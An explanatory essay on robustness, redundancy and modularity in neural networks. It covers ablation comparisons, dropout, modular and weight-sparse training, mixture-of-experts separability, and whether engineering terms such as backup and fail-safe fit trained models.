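The ablation experiments show whether damage to a group of neurons stays local, but not whether someone could improve the group without side effects. To test this, an experimenter could retrain only a model's arithmetic neurons on sums it gets wrong, then check its grammar and its physical and social reasoning. As a control, the experimenter could retrain the same number of random neurons from the same layers.

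Replacement is a harder test because a new module has to produce outputs that the rest of the network can use. Suppose we train two copies of Béna and Goodman's network, and a module outputs +1 for an odd digit in one copy and −1 in the other. Each copy works well, but if we swap those modules, both networks will give the wrong digit. Chen and colleagues' substitution test avoids this problem only because it uses a head from the same network.

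We can use masks to test whether a network reuses weights. If the same subtask occurs in two parts of a larger task, we can train a mask for each occurrence and see whether the two masks keep the same weights. Béna and Goodman cite Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber among studies showing that networks with specialised parts don't always recombine them to solve new problems.

The neurons that language models use for arithmetic in both digits and words are a promising sign of reuse, but they might do a different job in each task. Retraining them on sums written in digits would help settle this. If they form a reusable module, the model should also get better at the same sums written in words.

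## How training, size and architecture change the results

A network's robustness and modularity depend partly on its design and training. To find out how much, we have to compare networks, and we can draw the wrong conclusion from a comparison even when every measurement is correct.

### Comparing networks fairly

Suppose two models take the same four-choice test before and after we remove a tenth of their attention heads:

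| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact accuracy | 85% | 45% |
| Damaged accuracy | 55% | 35% |
| Points lost | 30 | 10 |
| Share of accuracy kept | 65% | 78% |
| Share kept after subtracting 25% for guessing | 50% | 50% |

Models A and B each lost half of their score above guessing. A lost 30 of 60 points and B lost 10 of 20, so B seems much more robust if we compare only the points lost.

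A difference in baseline accuracy can also make the better model look more robust. Suppose the right answer's lead is normally distributed across questions with a standard deviation of 1 logit, and its mean is 1 logit in a weak model and 2 in a strong one. The weak model answers 84% of the questions correctly and the strong one 98%. If damage lowers every lead by 1 logit, their accuracies fall to 50% and 84%. The weak model loses 34 percentage points and the strong one 14, although the damage to their logits was identical.

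Comparing models with equal intact scores avoids both problems, but if we stop a large model's training early to match a small model's score, the two differ in length of training as well as size. When we can't match the scores, we should at least correct for guessing and report the logit difference alongside accuracy.

A fair comparison between models also requires equal damage, which removing the same number of parts doesn't guarantee. When Gupta and colleagues removed ten retrieval heads from each Pythia model, the share of the deficit that the rest of the network restored fell from about 80% in Pythia-410M to 29% in Pythia-12B. At an equal deficit of 0.5 logits, it fell from about 110% to 24%. Both comparisons show the same trend, but only the second shows that Pythia-410M could fully recover from a 0.5-logit deficit.

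Two copies of a network with identical settings but different random starting weights will differ after training. Suppose robustness scores vary between copies of the same design with a standard deviation of 3 points. If we train one copy of each of two designs, the difference between their scores has a standard error of √(3² + 3²) = 4.2 points, so a gap of 4 points could easily be chance. With five copies of each, the standard error is 1.9 points. Testing more prompts doesn't solve this problem. Gupta and colleagues' confidence intervals, for example, cover variation between prompts but not between separately trained models. Training several copies of a large language model is expensive, so most comparisons of model size use only one copy per size.

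### Training with parts missing

*Dropout* exposes a network to the loss of neurons while it is still learning:

1. At each training step, set each neuron's output to zero with probability p.
2. Divide the surviving outputs by 1 − p, so that their total stays the same on average.
3. Update the weights as usual, and choose a new random set of neurons for the next step.
4. After training, keep all the neurons on.

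A simple case shows why this encourages redundancy. Suppose the network's output is a sum of contributions c₁, c₂ and so on, one from each neuron, and training minimises the squared error. Dropout then adds this to the average error:

added error = p ÷ (1 − p) × (c₁² + c₂² + …)

With dropout at p = 0.5, one neuron that contributes 10 adds 100 to the error, while ten neurons that contribute 1 each add 10. Both arrangements give the same output when every neuron is on, so training favours the one that spreads the contribution across ten neurons. Deep networks are more complicated, but the same pressure should apply.

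Dropout can lower accuracy, because a network that spreads each job over many neurons has less capacity for other jobs. When Filan and colleagues added dropout to their pruned Fashion-MNIST networks, the n-cut for four groups fell from 1.88 to 1.73, but accuracy on new images also fell, from 89.3% to 86.9%.

*Stochastic depth* skips whole layers at random during training, so it should help a network pass the layer-deletion test. But Veit and colleagues' image classifiers tolerated the deletion of single layers without it, so we would need to compare otherwise identical networks trained with and without stochastic depth to find out how much it adds.

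We can also add random noise instead of switching parts off. If the noise in each contribution has a standard deviation of s times the contribution's size, the added error is s² × (c₁² + c₂² + …), which is the dropout formula with a different constant. *Poisson* noise has a variance equal to the average signal, so a strong signal is noisier in absolute terms but less noisy relative to its size.

*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports that networks trained with either kind of noise developed modular solutions to problems that divide into separate parts. A penalty without noise had the same effect. This is probably because a connection between unrelated parts brings in noise but no useful information, so training weakens it. With little training data, the modular networks performed much better on unfamiliar inputs than fully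 connected ones. These results depend on the problem having separate parts.

Tolerance of one kind of damage may not extend to others. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a mixture-of-experts model to work with only some of its experts. When they used the same number of experts throughout training, the model worked well with that number but poorly with others. They solved this by choosing the number at random for each document. By contrast, Garg and Beck found that training with half the numbers corrupted also helped their model tolerate heavier corruption.

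Neither experiment tests a different kind of damage. Dropout replaces outputs with zero, so it doesn't expose a network to the enormous wrong values that a flipped exponent bit can produce. The best test would be to train several copies with each method and plot a damage curve for every kind of damage, including kinds absent from the training of all the copies.

### Where modularity comes from

*Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (Kashtan and Alon, 2005) suggests why some networks become modular without being selected for modularity. In the study, a computer evolved small logic circuits by random variation and selection. One goal was to output 1 if inputs X and Y differed and inputs Z and W also differed. With a fixed goal like this, the evolved circuits were usually not modular. Modular circuits evolved when the goal kept switching between "both pairs differ" and "at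 least one pair differs". Both goals require comparing X with Y and Z with W, so a circuit with a separate part for each comparison can adapt by changing only the part that combines the results.

In *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013), Clune, Mouret and Lipson kept the goal fixed and added a cost for connections. The networks that evolved became more modular than networks selected for performance alone. Their task, recognising patterns on the left and right of a small artificial retina, divided naturally into parts. Removing unnecessary connections can reveal a division that the task already has, even though a connection cost doesn't reward modules directly.

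Both studies used evolution instead of gradient descent, and their networks were tiny. The studies are useful here as a source of ideas for training methods.

### Adding a penalty for connections between groups

Filan and colleagues tried to lower the n-cut directly. Their clustering method looks for the lists of numbers that averaging between neighbours shrinks least, and a list's *eigenvalue* is the fraction by which it shrinks (0.18 in the earlier four-neuron example). A network that is easy to divide has several small eigenvalues, so they trained with:

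loss = prediction loss + 0.1 × (second + third + fourth smallest eigenvalues)

They tested this on ten small digit classifiers, with ten ordinary ones for comparison:

| Training | n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffles | Networks that beat all 50 shuffles | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, unpruned | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| Penalty, unpruned | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
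| Ordinary, pruned | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| Penalty, pruned | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

In unpruned networks, the penalty lowered the n-cut without reducing accuracy. But the penalised networks were less modular on average than copies with their weights shuffled, so the improvement seems to come from the sizes of the weights rather than from how training arranged them. With pruning, the arrangement did improve, but the error rate rose from 6.6% to 10.4%, although Filan and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small.

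Another method takes less computation because it acts only before training. It gives each hidden neuron one of ten random labels, then multiplies the starting weights between differently labelled neurons by 0.6 and those between matching ones by 4.6. The average weight size stays the same, because 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 1. In simple networks this increased clusterability with no loss of accuracy. It had much less effect in convolutional networks, but the factors used there were weaker (0.8 and 2.8), so the comparison isn't quite fair.

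Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, choose the groups before training and reward the network for keeping its weights inside them:

C = squared weight inside the groups ÷ total squared weight

loss = prediction loss − λ × C

The strength of the reward is set by λ, which is 40 in the paper. (The paper gives the extra term a minus sign in one place and a plus sign in another, but the aim is to increase C.) In the four-neuron example, with weights of 1.0 inside the groups and 0.1 between them, C is 2 ÷ 2.02 = 0.99, although only 91% of the total absolute weight is inside the groups. Squaring therefore puts most of the pressure on large weights between groups and very little on small ones, even if there are many.

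When Golechha and colleagues divided an ordinary image classifier into two groups after training, C was about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random division. With the reward, a one-layer transformer learned clock-style addition perfectly, and its C reached almost 1.

Each of the four groups was tested by running the network with only that group switched on, and then with only that group switched off. In an image classifier, one group was both sufficient and necessary for recognising deer. In GPT-2-small, trained further on Wikipedia text with the reward, one or two groups were enough for most correct predictions. In a model trained on the same text without the reward, a large share of predictions needed three or four groups.

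This is good evidence that the groups specialised, but it doesn't show that GPT-2-small now consists of separate modules. The reward applied only to the weights that carry information into each layer of neurons, so the weights that carry it out, and the attention heads, could still mix the groups. Golechha and colleagues report smaller circuits in their image classifiers. Smaller circuits should be easier to study, but a direct test of interpretability would measure how well people can predict a network's behaviour from its parts.

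*Brain-inspired modular training*, which Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, introduced, gives every neuron a position in space and charges for long connections:

loss = prediction loss + λ × sum of (absolute weight × length of connection)

Normally we can swap two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, without changing the loss, so training doesn't favor placing related neurons close together. A penalty on the length of connections makes training favor layouts where they are close. On simple tasks such as calculating formulas and adding numbers, Liu and colleagues could see the modules in diagrams of networks trained with this penalty.

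A tidy diagram can mislead, because rearranging the neurons of an ordinary network can also tidy its diagram without changing the n-cut. We should compare the trained network's n-cut with those of its shuffles as well as looking at the diagram. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends the method to reinforcement learning and adds ways to extract the modules and work out their functions, so the conclusions depend less on the diagram.

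### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI took a stricter approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025). They trained small language models on Python code and, instead of adding a penalty to the loss, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every update. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until only about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. They also allowed only a quarter of the activations to be nonzero.

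They then tested 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string of text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could keep the task loss at 0.15 when everything outside the circuit was fixed at its average value. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on Python code. Matching the two models' loss matters because a sparse model that had learned less might also have smaller circuits.

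The circuit for quotation marks has 9 connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has appeared, another records its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. Gao and colleagues tested this prediction and found the error in both this model and dense models of similar ability. Predicting an unexpected failure is stronger evidence of understanding than finding a small circuit. However, they chose the three circuits they studied closely because these looked simple, and each still took a researcher about a day.

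The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both in training and in use. Making sparse models larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made them more capable and their circuits smaller, but Gao and colleagues doubt that such models will ever match the most capable dense ones.

A follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), tried to explain the surviving weights one at a time and succeeded for a substantial fraction of them, far more often than in dense models. But a single weight can do different things in different circuits, so an explanation based on one task may be incomplete.

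Sparsity may also reduce robustness. The limit on weights discourages a model from using more neurons than it needs for a concept, which can leave fewer spare neurons. Some redundancy remained in the bracket circuit, where Gao and colleagues merged a few apparently redundant parts by hand. Comparing damage curves for sparse and dense models with equal loss would show whether modularity and redundancy conflict in these networks.

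### Experts trained to be separable

A mixture-of-experts model consists of distinct blocks, but they don't necessarily do distinct jobs. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) tested this in Command A+, a large language model, using rules fixed in advance. The first test compared the sets of experts that mattered most for different kinds of text. In another model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the sets for two languages had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.60, while those for a language and a task had an overlap of only 0.19. In Command A+, the overlaps were 0.49 and 0.40, so the experts for languages were hardly distinct from those for tasks.

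They then ablated the experts associated with each of six languages or skills. Under a strict rule that allowed for sampling error, only Arabic had a separable group. A looser rule also accepted Spanish and maths, but Spanish passed by 0.002 and code failed by 0.009, so a slightly different threshold would have changed the count. The results also depended on the text used. Removing the Spanish experts had little effect on other languages in one collection of passages, but it harmed performance on Arabic in Wikipedia text.

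Wang and colleagues tried to make experts separable by changing the training. In their standard model, each token can use any 8 of 127 experts, plus one that is always on. In EMO, the router averages its expert scores over a whole document, selects a pool of experts, and picks every token's experts from that pool. Since a document usually stays on one subject, experts that are often used together come to specialise in related subjects, without anyone having to label the documents.

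Mixture-of-experts models are usually trained with an extra loss term that encourages them to use all their experts equally. Calculating this term over only a few documents pushes the tokens of each document towards many different experts. Wang and colleagues calculated it over a much larger set of documents, so different documents could use different experts while overall use stayed even.

They trained EMO and a standard model with the same architecture on a trillion tokens:

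| | Standard | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K | 13.9 | 12.0 |
| Points lost when keeping the best 25% of experts for a subject | about 10 | about 1 |
| Points lost when keeping the best 12.5% | about 15 | about 3 |

A 15-point fall from 42.4% on MMLU would leave the standard model at about 27%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. EMO is clearly more separable. Wang and colleagues also say that it matches the standard model when complete, but it seems to be slightly worse. It scored lower in four of the five comparisons, and in the same four when they trained a second pair of models on 130 billion tokens.

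Keeping a random selection of experts soon reduced EMO's performance to the level of guessing. EMO therefore tolerates losing experts that a subject doesn't need, which is a benefit of modularity, but it doesn't have spare experts that can replace any others.

Some evidence suggests that EMO is easier to interpret than the standard model. When Wang and colleagues grouped tokens by the experts they used, EMO's groups corresponded to subjects such as health or US politics, while the standard model's corresponded to kinds of word, such as prepositions. An AI system wrote the descriptions of the groups, so it would be worth checking them with people who don't know which model each group came from.

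They also ran a test similar to the repair test in the previous section, in which they removed 32 experts, trained them further, and put them back. The full model improved, but less than the 32 experts did on their own. To show that the repair was local, we would also need to check that the full model didn't get worse at other subjects.

### Longer training and lower precision

Training a model for longer usually improves it, but it can also make the model more sensitive to later changes. In *Scaling Laws for Precision*, published in 2024, Kumar, Ankner and colleagues trained hundreds of language models, rounded their weights to fewer bits, and fitted a formula to the increase in loss:

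extra loss = C × Dᵃ ÷ Nᵇ × e^(−P/c)

D is the number of training tokens, N is the number of weights and P is the number of bits per weight after rounding. C, a, b and c are positive constants estimated from the results. For a model of a given size, rounding does more damage if the model was trained on more data.

Suppose a is 0.5, so training on four times the data doubles the extra loss from rounding. If the longer training lowers the intact loss from 3.00 to 2.94 but raises the extra loss from 0.10 to 0.20, the rounded model's loss rises from 3.10 to 3.14. Someone who planned to round the weights would then have got a better model by stopping training earlier.

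In 2025, Springer, Goyal and colleagues found a similar problem with further training. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* compares versions of OLMo-1B, an open language model, after 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. After both were trained further to follow instructions, the second version scored over 2% lower on several standard tests. It had been the better model before, but having more to lose can't explain why it ended up with the lower score. Random noise in the weights also did more harm to models that had been trained for longer.

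The effect of training length is hard to isolate. Developers usually make smaller updates towards the end of a run, so a late version of a model differs from an early one in the size of its recent updates as well as in the amount of data it has trained on. A fair comparison would use a separate, complete run for each training length.

Work in 2026 shows that the total loss from rounding and the ability to repair it can change in different directions as model size changes. Gupta and colleagues' Pythia models were all trained on the same number of tokens, so the 410M model had about 29 times as many tokens per weight as the 12B model. Kumar and colleagues' formula implies that rounding should therefore harm the 410M model more. But when Gupta and colleagues rounded retrieval heads, the 12B model kept a larger share of the deficit after repair.

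These results are compatible because Gupta and colleagues adjusted the number of rounded heads to make the deficits similar. In Pythia-2.8B, even rounding 170 heads didn't produce a deficit of 0.5 logits. Rounding may therefore damage a large model less, but the model may also repair a smaller share of that damage.

The pattern of redundancy also changes during training. Chen and colleagues trained an image classifier for 100 passes through its data and recorded how well its heads could substitute for one another. In one late layer, the pattern's similarity to the final pattern was 0.61 after 25 passes, 0.24 after 50 and 0.79 after 75. This was a single training run, but it suggests that redundancy measured partway through training may not match that of the finished model.

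### The position of the normalisation layers

Residual connections let a signal bypass a missing layer, but how much a deletion matters also depends on where the network rescales the running total. There are two common arrangements:

post-norm: new total = rescaled (total + layer's output)

pre-norm: new total = total + layer's output, where only the layer's input is rescaled

Suppose every layer's output has length 1 and is at right angles to the total of the outputs before it. In a pre-norm network, the total grows. After 100 layers its length is √100 = 10, so the last layer supplies only a small part of it, and deleting that layer hardly changes the total's direction. In a post-norm network, the total is rescaled to length 1 after every layer. This shrinks the newest output to 1 ÷ √2 = 0.71 and all the earlier ones by the same factor. After ten more layers, an output has shrunk to about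 3% of that 0.71.

In this example, deleting the last layer does far more harm in the post-norm network, although we assumed nothing about which layers had learned something useful. Real layers can learn to produce larger or smaller outputs, so trained networks may behave differently. But the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models in the layer-deletion studies are all pre-norm, which may explain part of their tolerance to losing layers. Training two models that differ only in the position of the normalisation layers would show how much of that tolerance comes from pre-norm.

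### Why larger models can have better substitutes but repair less

Two results about model size seem to conflict. Chen and colleagues found better substitutes for deleted heads in larger models, but Gupta and colleagues removed retrieval heads and found that larger models restored a smaller share of the loss.

The studies measured different things. Suppose a deleted head added 1.0 to the right answer's logit, and another head in the same layer adds 0.4. If an experimenter multiplies the second head's output by 3.5, it adds 1.4, which makes up for the entire loss. Without this scaling, it still adds 0.4 and makes up for none of the loss. The first head is therefore completely replaceable by Chen and colleagues' measure, even though the network hasn't compensated at all.

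In fact, the second head can't respond to the deletion. Heads in the same layer work side by side on the same input, so removing one doesn't change what the others do. Any response has to come from later layers. Chen and colleagues looked for substitutes only within the same layer, so their score and the unaided response mostly concern different components:

| | Chen and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues |
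|---|---|---|
| What they remove | one head | a group of retrieval heads |
| Where the replacement comes from | the same layer | the rest of the network |
| Who chooses and adjusts it | the experimenter, for each input | nobody |
| Score | KL divergence | logit difference between two names |
| Result in larger models | better substitutes | a smaller share restored |

Recovery depends heavily on how much the experimenter chooses. In one of Chen and colleagues' image classifiers, average recovery was 0.37 when they chose both the substitute and its strength for each image, 0.12 when they chose only the substitute, and 0.0015 when they chose neither.

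Larger models also have more heads to choose from. Chen and colleagues calculated the smallest set of heads in a layer that could replace all the others, given a minimum substitution score. This set fell from 80% of the heads in the smallest image model to 35% in the largest, and from 95% to 70% across the Qwen2.5 models. But having more possible substitutes helps a network only if it can select and amplify the right one. The larger models that Gupta and colleagues tested also had less suppression to release, which separately explains part of the decline they measured.

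Both trends could therefore hold in the same models, but the studies used different model families and tasks. Measuring substitution and unaided repair on the same heads and prompts in all six Pythia models would test whether they do.

Which result is more useful depends on whether someone can intervene. Chen and colleagues trained a small program to look at the information entering an image classifier's last layer and choose which 6 of its 12 heads to keep. The KL divergence from the intact model was 0.028, compared with 0.051 when a standard importance score chose the heads and 0.013 for the best possible choice. The program didn't make the classifier run faster. Someone who removes heads on purpose can use a program like this to take advantage of the substitutes. After an unexpected fault, the network has only its unaided response, so a good substitution score is weak evidence that it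 will keep working well.

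## Whether engineering terms fit systems that were trained and not designed

An experimenter can measure how well one attention head replaces another and still be unsure whether to call the replacement a spare. In engineering, a spare is a part that someone includes in case another part fails, but nobody included a language model's heads for that reason. Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with brains, which nobody designed.

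### The argument about brains

In *Crash Testing an Engineering Framework in Neuroscience*, Chirimuuta argues that engineering concepts help neuroscientists define robustness in measurable terms, suggest mechanisms that might produce it, and quantify it. Sterling and Freed's safety factors for the retina are an example. But she also argues that brains differ from engineered objects in ways that make these concepts fit less well.

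One difference between a brain and a bridge is that a brain's upkeep and robustness are a single process. A bridge stands up without doing anything, and a separate crew maintains it. A nerve cell constantly breaks down and replaces its own proteins, and the process that keeps it working also restores it after a disturbance. We therefore can't say that one mechanism does the cell's job and another protects it.

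A brain's inputs and chemistry also change all the time, so it is hard to say what undisturbed operation would be. And unlike a thermostat, which has a setting, a brain may have no steady state to return to. An animal that learns and ages may recover from an injury by functioning well with its brain in a new state.

Chirimuuta considers two replies. The first is that engineering terms are only labels, so neuroscientists can use "redundancy" without assuming that brains resemble machines. But this makes the terms much less useful, because a label that implies nothing about mechanisms can't help researchers decide which mechanism to look for. The second is that engineering covers more than bridges, including control systems that adjust constantly to changing conditions. This answers some of the worries about upkeep and routine disturbance, but a brain still lacks a specification, which even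 an adaptive autopilot has.

She concludes that the terms are idealisations, like the frictionless slope a physicist assumes when calculating how fast a sledge goes downhill. The answer is useful as long as the physicist remembers that real slopes have friction.

### Difficulties that disappear when the weights are fixed

Most of these problems are smaller in a network that has finished training. Its weights need no upkeep, and a deleted attention head stays deleted. In ordinary use, only the occasional hardware fault disturbs its internal activity, so undisturbed operation is easy to define. An experimenter can also run the intact model on the same input, compare every activation, and restore the deleted head exactly by reloading its weights.

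Engineering terms again become hard to apply when the weights can change. If we delete a neuron halfway through training and continue, the loss rises, and the same process that was already training the remaining neurons adjusts them in response. Repair is then as hard to separate from learning as upkeep is from robustness in a nerve cell. Dropout also makes missing neurons a routine part of training.

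Long answers are an intermediate case. The weights are fixed, but if damage changes one word of the answer, the model computes every later word from a different text. It may still reach a good answer through text that the intact model would not have written, and comparing the two models' activations would then be a poor test of whether the damaged one had recovered.

### Difficulties that training adds

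*Modern Alchemy*, by Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij, makes a stronger objection, aimed at cognitive scientists who want to reverse engineer the mind. Reverse engineering means extracting know-how from something people made, and the paper argues that it can't make sense of things nobody engineered. The paper quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who describes the method as analysing "the design considerations that must have governed its creation". A trained network falls between the engineered and the unengineered. People made it without deciding what each attention head should do, so there were usually no design considerations behind an individual head.

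Their main example, porcelain, also shows why similar behaviour is weak evidence of similar construction. Europeans spent centuries trying to copy Chinese porcelain. In 1794 Josiah Spode produced bone china, which looked similar but had different ingredients, including ash from cattle bones. Similarly, a network can have the same damage curve as a machine with spare parts even if the network has no spare parts.

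We also have to infer what a part is for. For example, researchers described some heads as "moving names" after watching what they did on one kind of sentence. That description may be too narrow to cover what the heads do on other text.

Researchers must choose what counts as a part of a trained network, and that choice can determine whether the network counts as redundant. Suppose two attention heads in one layer always produce the same output and either is enough. The network has a spare if we count heads, but a single point of failure if we count layers. An engineer can identify the parts of a machine by checking which ones break or come off separately, but there is no such test for a trained network. McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers, while acknowledging that the right unit of analysis was unclear and that layers were probably too coarse.

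Neurons aren't always better units, because one neuron can help to represent many features. Suppose two neurons represent three features like this:

| Feature | Both neurons | Second neuron deleted |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | (−0.5, 0) |
| C | (−0.5, −0.87) | (−0.5, 0) |

Without the second neuron, the network can still recognise A but can't tell B from C. The neuron was therefore not redundant, but it didn't store B or C either. No deletion of neurons would remove only the network's ability to recognise C.

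Most ablations don't simulate anything that happens to a network in use. Rushing and Nanda write that they first assumed models were repairing themselves intentionally, and became more cautious after finding that some of the effect came from normalisation. A claim about ablation is directly useful to someone who plans to delete heads, but otherwise it is mainly evidence about how the network works.

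### Whether redundancy needs a purpose

Dropping the ISO standard's requirement of purpose lets the term "redundancy" apply to networks, but some philosophers would object that a thing's function depends on its history. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but only the pumping is its function, because pumping is why natural selection preserved hearts. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) uses the heart to introduce this view.

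The view can be extended to networks by treating training as a kind of selection. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) suggests that the function of a set of weights is its role in minimising the loss. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) counts an outcome as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to create or reinforce the behaviour that led to it. Both works are about what a model's internal states represent, but the idea also applies to damage. A head would be redundant in the full sense only if its ability to compensate for a failure had helped to lower the loss during training.

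We can work out when that could happen from the earlier example, in which component B contributes only if component P is missing:

contribution = 2 × [a + (1 − a) × b]

Now let b, the strength of B, be any number from 0 to 1. Increasing b raises the contribution at a rate of 2 × (1 − a). While P is present, a is 1 and the rate is zero, so gradient descent does not strengthen B. If training also includes a penalty that shrinks weights, B will gradually disappear. But if dropout removes P in a tenth of the training steps, the average rate is 0.2, and B can develop.

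A spare therefore needs either failures during training or some other job in the intact network that keeps it in use. For example, if P does not respond to some inputs, training may strengthen B to handle them. When an experimenter then removes P, B may respond to other inputs in the same way. In that case, training selected B to handle the inputs that P missed, not to compensate for damage.

Dropout makes components fail during training, although people generally use it to improve accuracy on new examples, not to prepare a network for damage. McGrath and colleagues found that their model compensated for ablations even though it was trained without dropout. They remark that this seems to waste parameters, since the model will never experience an ablation in use. They refer to the zoologist Nikolaas Tinbergen, who distinguished how a trait works from what it is good for and how it arose. Ablation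 experiments mainly address how a trait works.

The ability to compensate could also be a by-product. Edelman and Gally argue that degeneracy is both necessary for natural selection and an inevitable outcome of it, so overlapping abilities would appear even if selection never favored them as protection. Overlap could arise similarly in a network, because gradient descent strengthens any component that reduces the remaining error and doesn't limit each function to one component. Rushing and Nanda report that GPT-2-small's backup name movers also move names in more general text. Their use there could explain why these heads exist, even if no components failed during training.

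On a rival view, a part has a function if it can perform it, whatever the origin of that capacity. Sails fitted for fun would count as a backup for a boat's engine because they can move the boat if the engine fails. The usual worry is that this view counts lucky accidents, so that a wardrobe that happens to hold up a sagging ceiling would be a structural support. The historical view instead excludes too much, a problem that *Making AI Intelligible* describes for creatures with no evolutionary past. If someone produced an exact copy of GPT-2's weights by chance, none of the copy's attention heads would have a function on the historical view, although the copy would behave just like the original.

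The capacity view is better for predicting how a network responds to damage today, because two networks with identical weights respond identically whatever their histories. The history matters if training continues. A spare part that exists only because of dropout should fade once dropout stops and a penalty shrinks unused weights, while a spare that has another function should remain. It therefore makes sense to call a part redundant if it can do the job, and to require separate evidence for any claim about why it is there.

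### What each term requires

A term is worth using if it predicts something that the observation "the score stayed high" doesn't.

| Term | What to show first | What it then predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | A stated function survives a stated class of perturbations | It also survives members of that class that nobody has tried |
| Safety factor | Capacity and normal demand, in the same unit | How much damage causes failure |
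| Copy redundancy | Either part does the whole job alone, in every condition tested | Losing one is harmless and losing both is not |
| Degeneracy | Different parts replace each other in some conditions but not others | Where replacement will fail |
| Backup | A part supports the function more after another part fails | Freezing its response makes that failure worse |
| Repair | The failed part works again | A second failure does no more harm than the first |
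| Module | Damage to a group stays local, and damage elsewhere spares it | People can retrain or replace the group without side effects |
| Fail-safe | Damage leads to a safer outcome, not just a worse score | Wrong answers give way to refusals or a stop |

*Robustness* transfers most easily because it requires no designer and no list of parts. The *safety factor* is harder to apply. Suppose a group of attention heads adds 6 logits to the right answer, which would otherwise score 2 logits below a competing answer. The heads add three times what is needed, so the safety factor is 3. If we scale all the heads down together, the answer should then change when they fall below a third of their normal strength. If it changes at half strength, other components must also have responded, and the factor was wrong. On a prompt where the right answer would otherwise be 5 logits behind, the factor is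 only 1.2, so a single figure for the whole model would be misleading.

*Copy redundancy* protects against failures only to the extent that the copies fail separately. If each of two parts fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 times. If half of each part's failures have a cause that disables both, they fail together about once in 200. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) makes this point about systems that combine several models. It cites evidence that models from different developers choose the same wrong answers more often than their individual errors would predict, and it calls an extra model with the same weaknesses "nominal redundancy". Inside a single network, two identical heads in one layer read the same activations, so a misleading input affects both. The second head could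 therefore be useless as a spare against bad inputs, even if it is a good one against hardware faults such as a flipped bit in the first head's weights.

*Degeneracy* can also support a prediction about distant parts of the system. In Whitacre and Bender's simulations, proteins with partly overlapping abilities withstood more deletions than groups of identical ones. But this advantage disappeared when only proteins that shared a function with the deleted ones could respond. About half of the degenerate systems' robustness came from proteins with no direct overlap. One could test a network for the same effect by deleting a head, freezing every later component that can't perform any of the head's functions, and checking whether the loss is higher than with the deletion alone.

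A trained network might not pass this test, because it has no general rule like that of the simulated proteins, which switch to whatever task needs doing. The closest equivalent is Rushing and Nanda's iterative inference, in which a later head does a job that earlier heads have left undone. When they gave the backup heads the activations that the name movers normally read, the backups began to move names. This fits the idea, but the swap is a drastic intervention, equivalent to removing every layer in between.

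In the weak sense of *backup*, a part only has to become more important after another part fails, as the known backups in GPT-2-small do. In the strong sense, it must also be almost inactive until then. Gong and colleagues simulated 100 backups of the strong kind, whose activity rose from about 0.04 to 0.42 when the primary component was removed. Scores calculated after the removal identified these backups, but scores calculated from the intact state did no better than chance. Since the method can detect such backups in a simulation, it is worth looking for them in a real network.

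*Repair* fits worst, although "self-repair" is a popular term. An ablated head doesn't recover, and a second ablation may remove the heads that made up for the first. Reloading the weights is a repair in the ordinary sense, and retraining can be one. When other components make up for the loss, "compensation" is more accurate.

Even that word needs more than an unchanged output. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which the output is y = x + f. Component x normally passes on the input u, and f is the response of a later component:

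| Later component | Intact output | Output with x removed |
|---|---|---|
| Always cancels x (f = −x) | u − u = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Steps in when x is missing | u + 0 = u | 0 + u = u |

Removing x doesn't change the output in either case, but only the second component preserves anything. To tell them apart, we have to check whether x's contribution reached the output before x was removed.

The term *module* is easier to justify when people drew the boundaries, as they do for the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. A tester then only has to show that the parts do separate jobs. If a clustering algorithm picked out a group of neurons, the tester also needs evidence for the boundaries.

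A *fail-safe* is the property that ordinary training is least likely to produce, because the loss on intact runs doesn't reward a network for failing safely. Suppose a model answers 80 questions out of 100 correctly, and damage reduces this to 50. It has failed fairly safely if it declines to answer 45 of the other questions and gets 5 wrong, but not if it gets all 50 wrong with full confidence. Accuracy is the same in both cases, so a tester has to count refusals and wrong answers separately. Engineers can also add a fail-safe from outside, for example by stopping the program when a checksum doesn't match, and the term then applies exactly as it does to a lorry's brakes.
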